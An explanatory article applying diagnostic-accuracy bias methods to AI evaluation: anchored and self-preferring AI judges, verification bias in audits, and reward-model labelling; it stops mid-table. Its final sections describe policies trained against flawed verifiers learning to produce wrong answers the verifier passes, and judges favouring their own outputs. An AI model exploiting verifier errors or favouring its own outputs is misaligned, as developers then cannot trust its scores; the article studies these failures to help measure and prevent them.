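The experiment can't establish whether the suggestions misled people. Choosing among 20 tags is tedious, and annotators may overlook some that apply. The control group found only 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while the group that saw GPT-4's list found 19. The control group may have missed 15 genuine cases, or GPT-4 may have applied the tag too broadly and the annotators may have gone along with it.

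The researchers could not check which group was right, because the tags are a matter of interpretation. Even people working without suggestions had only low or medium agreement with each other. A possible next step is to compare both groups' labels with those of the community workers who wrote the list of tags and labelled quotes themselves. Their labels would also be opinions, but GPT-4's suggestions would not have influenced them.

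Another way to check how annotators use GPT-4's suggested tags would be to mix in some irrelevant ones. If annotators accepted these nearly as often as GPT-4's tags, they would clearly be deferring to the list. If they rejected most of them, GPT-4's suggestions would more likely be helping them notice things they would otherwise miss.

The annotators in this experiment were crowdworkers, and experts might be harder to influence. Still, the results are reason enough not to grade a model on labels that people made with its help. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's score of 83% on the standard version of VerifyBench may be somewhat too high, because that model produced the provisional labels for the benchmark's annotators.

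### AI judges that see earlier scores

An earlier verdict can also influence an AI judge. This matters when an AI system revises an answer several times, because the judge's prompt may still contain the score from the previous round. It also matters when a developer uses a second judge to check the first.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without seeing an earlier score. The pass mark was 4. They picked the earlier scores at random from below the pass mark, so these scores contained no information about the texts, and any change in the ratings was bias.

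They collected 185,271 valid ratings. Seven of the eight models gave lower average ratings when the prompt described the text as a revision with a low earlier score. These four show the range:

| Judge | Change in average rating | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | No clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | No clear change |

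The effect was weakest for code review, where the average change was −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual questions. In closer tests of selected models, the presence of a low earlier score mattered more than its exact value. The judges may have been responding mainly to being told that an earlier version had failed.

The researchers also tested a classification task from industry, for which they had human labels. When the judge saw an earlier label, it failed to correct 48% of the errors it would have corrected on its own. It also changed 10% of its correct judgments to a wrong label that the researchers had assigned. A second judge that sees the first one's verdict is therefore a much weaker check than it appears.

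Neither asking the judge to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the earlier score reduced the overall effect. Leaving the score out of the prompt is safer, and this is easier with an AI judge than with a human colleague who has already heard the score.

### Judges that favour related models

Removing earlier scores doesn't help if the judge prefers a model's answers for other reasons. Kapetanovic and colleagues list *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, among the known biases of AI judges.

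A judge's overall accuracy can hide this bias. Suppose model A judges its own answers against model B's, and each model gives the better answer in half of the pairs. A recognises the better answer 90% of the time when it is its own, but only 70% of the time when it is B's. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which seems acceptable. But A picks its own answer correctly in 45% of all pairs and wrongly in another 15%, so it appears to beat an equally good model by 60% to 40%.

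The developer can find this bias by having people label a sample of pairs and calculating the judge's accuracy separately for pairs that A should win and pairs that B should win. These two accuracies are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the target condition "A is better". They can differ because A now always stands for the same model. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives A's true share as $(0.60+0.70-1)/0.60$, or 50%.

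Hiding the models' names removes part of the problem. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which language models' agreement with a text dropped from 95% to 15% when only its stated source changed. But even with the names hidden, a judge may favour an answer whose style or reasoning resembles its own.

The resemblance can also come from training. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model later acts as the judge, it may favour the small model's answers because they resemble its own. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a report of this bias, called *preference leakage*, by Li and colleagues. Even a weaker bias than in the example above could decide a close comparison. If the judge were right on 85% of the pairs the small model should win and 75% of those it should lose, the small model would beat an equally good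 rival by 55% to 45%.

### Reward models from the same family

A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels can learn such preferences. Testing it on more labels from that judge won't reveal them, and testing it on labels from another language model may not help much either. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama scored 0.44 against the labels of unassisted people but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, although different companies developed the two models. Kohli's judges from different companies likewise shared many of their errors.

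The developer might therefore think that changing the judge had confirmed the reward model's quality, when the two agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. Human labels or outcome checks on a few hundred pairs would be a better test, provided the labelers don't see the reward model's scores.

### A policy that votes on its own answers

The most extreme case is a policy that produces its own labels, which makes it both the model being judged and the reference standard. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, the policy answers the same question many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every answer that matches it.

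This can work because the most common answer is often better than a typical one. Suppose there are two kinds of questions. On the first kind, the policy gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the second kind, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If training continues until the policy always gives what was originally its most common answer, the results depend on the mix of questions:

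| Questions of the first kind | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 62% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 54% | 100% |

The reward rises to 100% in every row, while accuracy rises in the first, stays the same in the second and falls in the third. In all three rows, the policy ends up getting none of the second kind of question right, where it used to get one in five.

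The example assumes that learning to answer one question doesn't affect the others. In practice, what the policy learns on easy questions may help it with harder ones, so accuracy could rise further than in the table. It could also fall much further, because a policy that answered "1" to every question would always agree with itself and earn the full reward.

Self-voting is more promising when there are many possible wrong answers. If a problem asks for a number, the policy's mistakes may be scattered over dozens of values, so the right answer can be the most common even if it appears in only 30% of attempts. With two choices, as in a preference pair, the right answer must appear in more than half of the attempts to win the vote.

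Before training, a developer can check a sample of questions with known answers to see how often the most common answer is right. With 200 questions, the result has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The developer should keep measuring accuracy on such questions during training, since the reward can't show when the policy starts to get worse.

Another option is to train only on questions where one answer has a large majority. In the example, a threshold of 60% would remove every question with a wrong label, but this filter would work less well with real models. Kohli found that nine AI judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which they all agreed.

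### When hiding the result makes the labels worse

In all these cases, hiding the model's verdict from whoever makes the labels would reduce the bias. But it can also remove useful evidence.

Taylor, Mallett and colleagues (2014), in *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, faced this problem when they planned a study of 334 patients with Crohn's disease, which inflames the bowel. They wanted to compare how well MRI and ultrasound find the disease in the small bowel, most of which a colonoscope can't reach. An expert panel would decide where each patient had the disease. The panel might rely too much on the MRI and ultrasound results if it saw them, but without them it might miss disease that it had few other ways of finding. The researchers decided to show the panel everything, including the results of both scans.

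Suppose a panel is right 75% of the time without the index test, the index test is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the panel doesn't see the test result, the test matches its labels only 70% of the time, and so appears to be 70% accurate. A sensible panel that sees the result follows the test whenever the two disagree. This raises the accuracy of the labels to 90%, but the test appears to be perfect because the labels always match it.

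So the better labels are useless for measuring the test. Medical researchers usually care most about that measurement, since it is the purpose of the study, but AI developers often want the labels themselves to train a reward model. It can therefore make sense to show raters a model's suggestions when they label training data, if this makes the labels more accurate, and to hide the suggestions when they label test data.

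In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), experts assessed the quality of 521 reports of clinical trials in children. For 276 of them, the experts used a tool in which GPT-3.5 suggested answers. The researchers published all the assessments but evaluated language models only on the 245 that the experts had made without help.

They measured agreement between the experts less carefully. Two experts assessed the same 20 reports, both with the tool. Their kappa was only 0.40, and even this may overstate their agreement, since both could have accepted the same suggestion from the tool.

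One compromise is to withhold only the most influential evidence. Handels and colleagues, citing Moons and Grobbee's *When should we remain blind and when should our eyes remain open* (2002), consider how much weight a panel is likely to give each piece of information. For a study of Alzheimer's disease, they recommend showing the panel the patient's first clinical examination, which is a small part of the record, but withholding the results of the biological tests under study, because these could dominate the decision. Similarly, a developer could show raters whether each quotation in an answer appears in its source, but hide the reward model's overall score.

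Taylor and colleagues planned a different safeguard, in which their panel would record whether each test result was clear or uncertain. If an uncertain MRI scan outweighed a clear result from another test, that would suggest incorporation bias. The researchers planned to review the first 50 patients for such problems before deciding whether they needed a second panel.

### Staged unblinding

In *staged unblinding*, the panel first makes a diagnosis without the index result, then sees it and makes a second diagnosis, so researchers don't have to choose between showing the result and hiding it. Of the 81 panel studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, 23 withheld the index result, 21 gave the panel all the available data, and only two used staged unblinding. Taylor and colleagues considered staged unblinding but thought it would take too much time and too many people for a study of their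 size.

It is much easier for AI labels, because raters already work in software that can save one answer before it shows them anything else. For preference pairs, the procedure could work like this:

1. The rater compares the two responses without seeing the model's choice, and the software locks the answer.
2. If the model chose the other response, the software shows the rater its choice and any reasons it gave.
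3. The rater keeps or changes the answer and writes down why.
4. An adjudicator who doesn't know either answer reviews a sample of the changed labels.

The developer uses the first answers to evaluate the model. The second answers are candidates for training data, and the adjudicator's verdicts show whether they are better than the first.

In the earlier example, where the model is right on 70% of pairs and the raters on 80%, they disagree on 380 of 1,000 pairs. The model is right in 140 of these and the raters in 240. If the raters switch to the model's answer 40% of the time, regardless of who is right, they change 152 labels, correcting 56 and spoiling 96. The adjudicator would find that most of the changes made the labels worse, and the developer should then train on the raters' first answers.

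But if each suggestion must come with reasons, the raters may be able to tell good ones from bad. Suppose they accept half of the 140 good suggestions and only a tenth of the 240 bad ones. They then correct 70 labels and spoil 24, which raises label accuracy from 80% to about 85%. Even a model that is less accurate than the raters can improve their labels if its reasons include things they missed and can check.

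The rater's first answer may influence the second. Handels and colleagues tried a similar two-stage procedure with three experts and 11 patients, but their second stage added two years of follow-up observations instead of an index test. The software locked the experts' first answers. Afterwards, the experts rated the influence of the first diagnosis on the second at 5.7 out of 10.

A rater who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so the second answers could make the model's suggestions look less useful than they are. For a sample of the disputed pairs, the developer could show the model's choice and reasons to a rater with no earlier answer to defend.

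## What goes wrong when only some outputs are checked, or are checked in different ways?

Few developers can afford to have people check every output, so they usually check the ones that seem most likely to be bad. This is a good way to find bad outputs, but it gives a misleading estimate of how many they miss. Medical researchers call this problem *partial verification bias*. It occurs when only some patients receive the reference standard and the result of the index test affects which ones do. If the remaining patients receive a different reference standard, the problem is called *differential verification bias*.

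### Counting only the checked outputs

Suppose an automatic screen flags 200 of 1,000 outputs as bad. Reviewers check all 200 and find that 160 are bad. They also check a random 80 of the 800 outputs the screen passed and find 8 bad ones.

| | Bad | Good | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| Passed | 8 | 72 | 720 | 800 |

The target condition here is "this output is bad". The reviewers checked every flagged output but only a tenth of the passed ones, so counting only the checked outputs gives badly wrong figures for the screen. Its sensitivity appears to be 160 out of 168, or 95%, and its specificity 72 out of 112, or 64%. Each checked output in the second row represents ten passed outputs, so the 800 passed outputs contain about 80 bad ones and 720 good ones. The sensitivity is then 160 out of 240, or 67%, and the specificity is 720 out of 760,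 or 95%. The screen misses a third of the bad outputs and seldom flags a good one, which is almost the opposite of what the first figures suggested.

Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) explain in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that when positive results are more likely to be checked, leaving out unchecked patients usually raises the apparent sensitivity and lowers the apparent specificity. Arifin and Yusof (2022) give an extreme example in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 went on to have angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, and 427 of those had a positive scan. Among the 471, the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14%.

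The diagnostic odds ratio may not show the bias at all. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the ratio is 36 with or without the weighting because the gain in sensitivity exactly offsets the loss in specificity.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the general form of this correction in 1983. Let $n_1$ be the number of flagged outputs and $n_0$ the number of passed ones. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of bad outputs that reviewers find among the ones they check in each group. If the unchecked outputs in a group are like the checked ones, the flagged group contains about $n_1p_1$ bad outputs and the passed group about $n_0p_0$. Therefore

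$$Se = \frac{n_1p_1}{n_1p_1+n_0p_0}, \qquad Sp = \frac{n_0(1-p_0)}{n_0(1-p_0)+n_1(1-p_1)}.$$

In the example, $p_1$ is 0.8 and $p_0$ is 0.1, which gives the 67% and 95% above. Weighting each checked output by one divided by its chance of being checked gives the same result. The weight is 1 for a flagged output and 10 for a passed one.

Some figures need no correction, such as the reviewers' finding that 80% of the flagged outputs were bad, which doesn't depend on how many passed outputs they checked. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) note in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that such *predictive values* are unbiased as long as only the index test's result (here, flagged or passed) determines which cases get checked. Sensitivity is different because it combines flagged and passed outputs, so the uncorrected figure depends on what share of each the reviewers checked.

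### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that reviewers choose at random among outputs with the same screen result. If they don't, but the developer has recorded what influenced their choices, the developer can apply the formula within smaller groups. Suppose 200 of the passed answers are long and 600 are short, and reviewers prefer to check long ones. They check 50 long answers and find 7 bad, then check 30 short answers and find 1 bad. The estimate is now 28 bad long answers and 20 bad short ones, 48 in all, which gives a sensitivity of 77% instead of 67%.

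That estimate is fragile because the one bad short answer the reviewers found counts as 20. If they had happened to find two, the sensitivity would have been 70%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* reports the same weakness in simulations of medical tests and recommends giving at least a confidence interval with every corrected figure.

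The problem is worse if the choice of outputs to check depends on something nobody recorded, because the same table of results can then fit very different sensitivities. If the reviewers found the 80 passed outputs through user complaints, a bad output might have been five times as likely to be checked as a good one. The 800 passed outputs would then contain only about 17 bad ones, and the screen's true sensitivity would be 90%. If the reviewers instead skipped long, technical answers, a bad output might have been only half as likely to be checked as a good one. The 800 would then contain about 145 bad outputs, and the sensitivity would be 52%.

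De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have, because the necessary information is missing. They can try a range of ratios, as above and as in one of the extensions that Arifin and Yusof describe. They can also calculate the extremes. The sensitivity would be 95% if all 720 unchecked outputs were good and 18% if all were bad. Any estimate between those limits depends on assumptions about how the reviewers chose which outputs to check.

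So it matters a good deal why cases go unchecked. Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, distinguish four reasons, and each has a counterpart in AI labelling:

| Reason | Medical example | AI counterpart | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A laboratory loses a few blood samples | A software fault deletes some labels | Leave those cases out |
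| Design | Doctors examine a random share of the women with a normal result on a cervical cancer test | Reviewers check a random tenth of the passed outputs | Weight the checked cases |
| Everyday practice | Only patients with a warning symptom have an endoscopy | Reviewers check what users complain about | Estimate the missing verdicts from recorded information |
| Impossibility | Doctors can't take a biopsy when the scan shows no lump | Nobody knows where in a huge program to look for a hidden fault | Use another check and report it separately |

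### Screening for heart disease in Uganda

A study of rheumatic heart disease shows how to plan for partial verification from the start. The disease damages the heart valves and can follow strep infections. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nurses with training could detect it in schoolchildren using a handheld ultrasound device.

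The nurses screened 11,198 children, and 522 had a positive result. Experts gave all 522 a full ultrasound examination, along with a random sample of 3,301 children who had screened negative. At least two members of an expert panel interpreted each examination without knowing the nurse's result, and another member settled disagreements. After the researchers excluded children with other heart conditions or incomplete age data, the results were:

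| Nurse's result | Diseased | Normal | No full examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 98 | 405 | 0 |
| Negative | 24 | 3,275 | 7,357 |

Among the fully examined children, the nurses' sensitivity was 80.3% and their specificity 89.0%. The Begg-Greenes formula, which corrects for the children who were not fully examined, scales the 24 cases the nurses missed in this group to about 78 among all the children screened. The corrected estimates are 56% for sensitivity and 96% for specificity.

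Rwebembera and colleagues used a more flexible method, *multiple imputation*. A statistical model estimated each unexamined child's chance of disease from the screening result, age, sex, weight and school class. The researchers filled in the missing diagnoses at random according to these chances, and did this 70 times. Averaging over the 70 datasets gave a sensitivity of 60.0% and a specificity of 96.3%. Differences between the datasets widen the confidence interval, so it reflects the uncertainty about the missing diagnoses.

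The imputed sensitivity is probably higher than the simple formula's because of the children's ages. The researchers matched the sampled negatives to the positives by age, so the sampled children were older on average than the unexamined ones. If younger children have the disease less often, the simple formula overestimates the number of missed cases.

The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 46.6% to 73.5%. The researchers had calculated that about 29 diseased children would be enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. They found 122, but the margin was still 13 points, partly because each missed case in the sample had to represent about three. However, 20 of the 24 missed cases were at the earliest stage, and none was advanced.

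The study also shows why it is useful to keep records on unchecked cases. The four nurses' apparent sensitivities ranged from 67% to 100%, but the researchers could not correct those figures because they had not recorded which nurse screened each unexamined child. An AI developer who changes screens halfway through a project will also be unable to correct each screen's figures unless the records show which version passed each output.

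### Selective checking in reward labelling

Developers often review only the outputs that an AI judge flags. The developer then learns that 80% of the flagged outputs are bad, but not what share of the unflagged outputs are bad ($p_0$), so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. If the developer also labels every unreviewed output as good, the 80 bad outputs that the judge missed enter the training data with the wrong label. A reward model trained on them will tend to miss the same kinds of bad outputs.

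*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases an AI judge did not flag. Sending experts only the cases the judge marks as uncertain would miss failures it did not detect. The paper also recommends analysing samples of high-risk cases separately.

The same limit applies to checking a sample of an AI system's findings. *One note in three* (2026) audited three AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. Language models searched the notes for errors, and a human check upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings. This is good evidence that most of the reported errors were real, but it can't reveal errors the models didn't report.

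Developers may also send people the preference pairs on which a reward model is least certain. This can make each label more useful for training, because a label on a pair the model already gets right changes the model little. But it can also make the model look worse than it is. Suppose the model is uncertain about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, and gets 60% of those right and 90% of the other 8,000. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but its accuracy on the pairs people check is only 60%. The checks also miss half of the model's 1,600 errors, because 800 are on pairs where it is confident, and those may well be the more harmful ones.

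If reviewers audit only the highest-scoring outputs, they can find bad outputs that the reward model scored high but not good ones that it scored low. Suppose 95 of the top 100 answers are good. A reward model that ranks most answers sensibly could produce that result, but so could one that gives a low score to every answer that admits uncertainty. The developer would have to read some low-scoring answers to tell the two models apart.

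The error rate among checked outputs can differ greatly from the rate among unchecked ones. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Yue and Vance compared AI labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments without the word "you", but 51% of those containing it four or more times. Comments deep in a discussion address someone more often than opening comments do. A developer who checked Haiku's labels only on opening comments would probably underestimate how often it wrongly flags replies.

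### Two standards in one study

Checking the remaining cases with a second, less accurate reference standard can still make a screen look more sensitive than it is. Suppose reviewers carefully check the 200 flagged outputs from the first example, and a quick automatic check covers all 800 passed ones. If the quick check makes no false alarms but finds only 40 of the 80 bad outputs among the passed ones, the other 40 are counted as correctly passed. The screen's apparent sensitivity is then 160 out of 200, or 80%, instead of 67%.

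The bias can also go the other way. If the quick check also marks a tenth of the 720 good outputs as bad, it will report 112 bad outputs among those that passed, and the apparent sensitivity will fall to 59%.

De Groot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test for elbow fractures, in which the patient tries to straighten the arm. Patients who couldn't had an X-ray. The rest received a phone call after 7 to 10 days and came back for an X-ray only if their answers met certain criteria. The original study combined the results as if the two standards were interchangeable.

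However, 181 patients who could straighten the arm had been X-rayed anyway, against the protocol. De Groot and colleagues used their results to estimate what X-rays would have shown in the whole group. With this correction, the share of patients with a negative result who had no fracture fell below the 97% the test needed to be useful for ruling fractures out. The correction assumes that the 181 were typical of patients who could straighten the arm. If doctors had chosen to X-ray the ones who seemed worst, the correction would overstate the number of missed fractures.

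Sometimes the two standards measure different things. When a pathologist examines a removed appendix, even a few inflamed cells count as appendicitis. If doctors instead wait to see whether the patient recovers, mild inflammation that clears up by itself does not count as appendicitis. De Groot and colleagues note that the more relevant question for patients may be whether they would recover without treatment, although doctors could not ethically withhold surgery from everyone to answer it.

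Lijmer and colleagues found that studies using different reference tests for positive and negative results reported diagnostic odds ratios 2.2 times as high as studies with a single reference test (95% interval 1.5 to 3.3). An increase of that size would make a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% appear to have about 86% for both. Other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. But the size is plausible, because the odds ratio rises 2.1 times, from 36 to 76, in the example where the quick check misses half of the bad outputs.

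### One reward scale, two meanings

Training mixes often combine standards too. A reward of 1 may mean that a policy's mathematics answer matches the key, and so is almost certainly correct, or only that an AI judge passed its essay.

Suppose half of the tasks are mathematics and half are essays. The answer key makes no errors, while the judge passes 95% of good essays and 50% of bad ones.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
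|---|---|---|
| Correct mathematics answers | 70% | 60% |
| Good essays | 60% | 70% |
| True average | 65% | 65% |
| Reward for mathematics | 70% | 60% |
| Reward for essays | 77% | 81.5% |
| Average reward | 73.5% | 70.75% |

The two policies are equally good on average, but A receives a higher reward. A 10-point improvement in mathematics adds 10 points to the reward for those tasks, while the same improvement in essays adds only 4.5, because the judge has a Youden's J of 0.45. Both policies also receive a higher reward for essays than for mathematics, even though A is better at mathematics.

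Here the task determines the standard, so comparisons within one kind of task are still fair. The bias is harder to remove if the reward model's score determines the standard, for example when answers with high scores go to an automatic check and the rest go to people. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each standard, and AI developers can do the same. They can also apply both standards to a random sample of outputs to learn how a pass under one compares with a pass under the other.

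### Rechecking only the disagreements

In *discrepant analysis*, researchers compare a new test with an imperfect reference standard, recheck only the cases on which the two disagree, and replace the reference verdict in those cases with the result of the recheck. Disagreements seem a reasonable place to look for errors because at least one of the two must be wrong in each, but the recheck misses any case in which both are wrong and agree.

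The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, warns against the method in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), with an example of 220 people:

| New test | Imperfect reference | People | Actually have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
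| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

At first the two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A perfect recheck of the nine disagreements supports the new test in eight of them, and agreement rises to 99.5%. The new test now seems to have a sensitivity of 45 out of 46, or 98%. Its true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86%, because both tests missed six people whom nobody rechecked.

Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because nobody looks again at the cases that already agreed. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the rate.

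The method is still in use. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes a test for infections of the brain and its lining. After the researchers investigated 62 disagreements between this test and the comparison methods, the share of reference-positive results that the test also found rose to 95.3%. The investigation left 34 of the disagreements unresolved.

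A recheck that works like the new test adds another bias. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies of a test that detects genetic material from gut infections. The rechecks also detected genetic material, so they could be expected to agree with the new test. They generally did when only the new test was positive, but they more often supported the standard methods when only those were positive. A similar problem is likely when an AI developer uses one language model to settle disagreements between another language model and human raters.

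### Cleaning labels that a model disputes

Some label cleaning works the same way. A developer trains a reward model and has experts recheck the labels that differ from its predictions. In the earlier example, where the model is right on 70% of pairs and raters are right on 80%, the experts would recheck 380 of 1,000 labels, and the model would be right on 140 of those pairs.

There is a good case for cleaning training data this way. If the experts are always right, they correct 140 of the 200 wrong labels, and label accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. Rechecking 380 random pairs would correct only about 76. How a label was chosen for rechecking doesn't affect whether its correction is right. The main drawback is that the model shares all 60 remaining errors, so a new model trained on these labels may learn them too.

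Applying the same procedure to test data distorts the measurement. The model's agreement with the labels rises from 62% to 76%, although its true accuracy is 70%, so the score goes from too low to too high. The rival model from the same example, which is right on 75% of pairs, would rise only from 65% to 72%. The better model now ranks below the worse one because nobody rechecked the labels that differed only from the better model's answers.

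A rise in agreement proves little, since replacing the experts with a coin toss would raise the first model's agreement to 81% while lowering the accuracy of the labels to 75%.

The developer can correct the measurement by also having the experts recheck a random sample of the agreed pairs. If they rechecked 62 of the 620 agreed pairs, they would find about 6 wrong labels, which implies about 60 among all 620. The model is therefore right on about 560 of the agreed pairs and 140 of the disputed ones, which gives the correct accuracy of 70%. The FDA likewise says that an unbiased estimate requires rechecking at least some of the agreed cases with a true reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found several modified versions of discrepant analysis that do this, but thought researchers still needed to establish whether they remove enough of the bias.

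If a developer only wants to know which of two reward models is more accurate, and by how much, experts can check just the pairs on which the models differ. On every other pair, the models are both right or both wrong, so those pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the first model and its rival differ on 400 of 1,000 pairs, and experts find the rival right on 225 and the first model right on 175. The rival is then 5 percentage points more accurate, but this result does not show how accurate either model is.

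### Random audits

The most dependable remedy for all these biases is to draw a random sample from all the outputs and check every output in the sample to the highest standard available. The developer should choose the sample without regard to any model's scores and keep it out of the training data.

The auditors should not see the model's verdicts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Auditors also need enough time and evidence. *One note in three* cites a comparison in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the extra errors may have been false alarms, but hurried experts could miss many real ones.

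Auditors also have to check every output in their sample. De Groot and colleagues describe a prostate cancer study in which 54 of the 145 men who qualified for a biopsy never had one, for unknown reasons. If auditors skip the hardest outputs, the ones they did check are no longer a random sample.

The size of the audit determines its precision. For a screen with a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 95%, where 24% of all outputs are bad, the approximate 95% margins are:

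| Outputs audited | Bad outputs expected | Margin for sensitivity | Margin for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | ±19 points | ±5 points |
| 400 | 96 | ±9 points | ±2.5 points |
| 1,600 | 384 | ±5 points | ±1.3 points |

Quadrupling the number of checks halves the margin of error. Estimates of sensitivity are less precise because only the bad outputs count towards them. If 1% of outputs were bad, an audit of 1,600 would contain about 16 bad outputs, and the margin of error for sensitivity would be 23 percentage points.

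A developer can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by checking some groups more heavily and weighting the results. In the first example, the reviewers used 200 of their 280 checks on flagged outputs. This helped them catch bad outputs, but the margin of error for sensitivity was about 15 points. With 80 checks on flagged outputs and 200 on passed ones, it would have been about 10 points. Naaktgeboren and colleagues say that no ready-made formula gives the right sample size for such designs in advance, so researchers should explain how they chose theirs.

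Yue and Vance extend this with a method that uses an AI model's scores to decide which comments people should label. Every comment has a known chance of selection, and weights based on that chance correct for the uneven sampling, so estimates of totals and similar statistics are unbiased however bad the AI model is. In simulated audits, the method's 95% intervals were reliable with 250 or more human labels. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, they were about three quarters as wide as those of a method that used the same predictions but sampled evenly.

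Even a good design needs many checks when failures are rare. Suppose a screen has flagged 500 harmful outputs and passed 100,000 others, and auditors find nothing wrong in a random 300 of those it passed. As many as 1% of the passed outputs could still be harmful, in which case the screen would have missed 1,000 harmful outputs and its sensitivity would be only 33%. To show that the sensitivity is at least 90%, the auditors would have to check about 5,400 passed outputs and find none harmful.

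## What changes when a model is trained against the labels?

Training a model against the labels makes the outputs they reward more frequent, including wrong ones, so an error that is rare at first can become common. In diagnostic medicine, patients don't adapt to the reference standard. A child's throat infection, for example, doesn't change to suit the laboratory culture, so an error that affects one patient in a hundred this year will probably affect about as many next year.

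Suppose a policy answers a hard question 1,000 times. The verifier passes all 50 correct answers and 10 of the 950 wrong ones, so its *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it passes, is about 1%. In a very simple model of training, all the rewarded answers become more frequent in the same proportion until the policy gives no others. The policy then answers correctly 83% of the time, but the verifier passes all of its wrong answers, so the false positive rate has risen from about 1% to 100%. If the policy had started with only 5 correct answers and the same 10 accepted errors, two thirds of its answers would end up wrong.

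### Why random errors mostly slow training down

How badly this turns out depends on which wrong answers the verifier passes. The easiest case is *random* error, where the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability $Se$, the verifier's sensitivity, and an incorrect one with probability $1-Sp$, its false positive rate. One formula covers both:

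$$E[\text{reward}] = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,c = \text{false positive rate} + J\,c$$

Setting $c$ to 0 leaves the false positive rate, and setting it to 1 gives $Se$.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the policy answer each question several times. It then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is correct, the average expected reward is the false positive rate plus $J\theta$. Subtracting this leaves $J(1-\theta)$ for a correct answer and $-J\theta$ for an incorrect one. The false positive rate cancels out, and J multiplies everything that remains. For example, a verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. When the policy is right half the time, correct answers score 0.3 above average instead of the 0.5 they would get from a perfect verifier. (GRPO also divides by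 the spread of the group's rewards, which affects the size of the push but not its direction.)

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this means over a whole training run. In their equations, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and grows towards 100% if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise therefore slows learning but doesn't change the final result, and a J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many training steps as error-free labels would need. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the verdicts. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

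The prediction about where training ends up depends on several conditions. A policy can't learn to answer a question if it never produces the right answer. The last errors also take longer to remove if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. Doubling the training time then eventually halves the share of wrong answers, rather than quartering it as it would with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi point out that the result also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, which is common in practice, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J. Real training runs are also finite. In the Python experiments, runs with a J of 0.3 reached scores of about 15 or 16, compared with 20.8 for error-free verdicts.

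### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which depend on a property of the question or the answer, such as its format. A policy can learn to avoid or produce that property, so the error rate changes during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with sums of several decimal numbers, whose answers a program can always check correctly. Trained with a perfect verifier, two small models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then introduced one kind of error at a time into the verifier and tracked the models' true accuracy.

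| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
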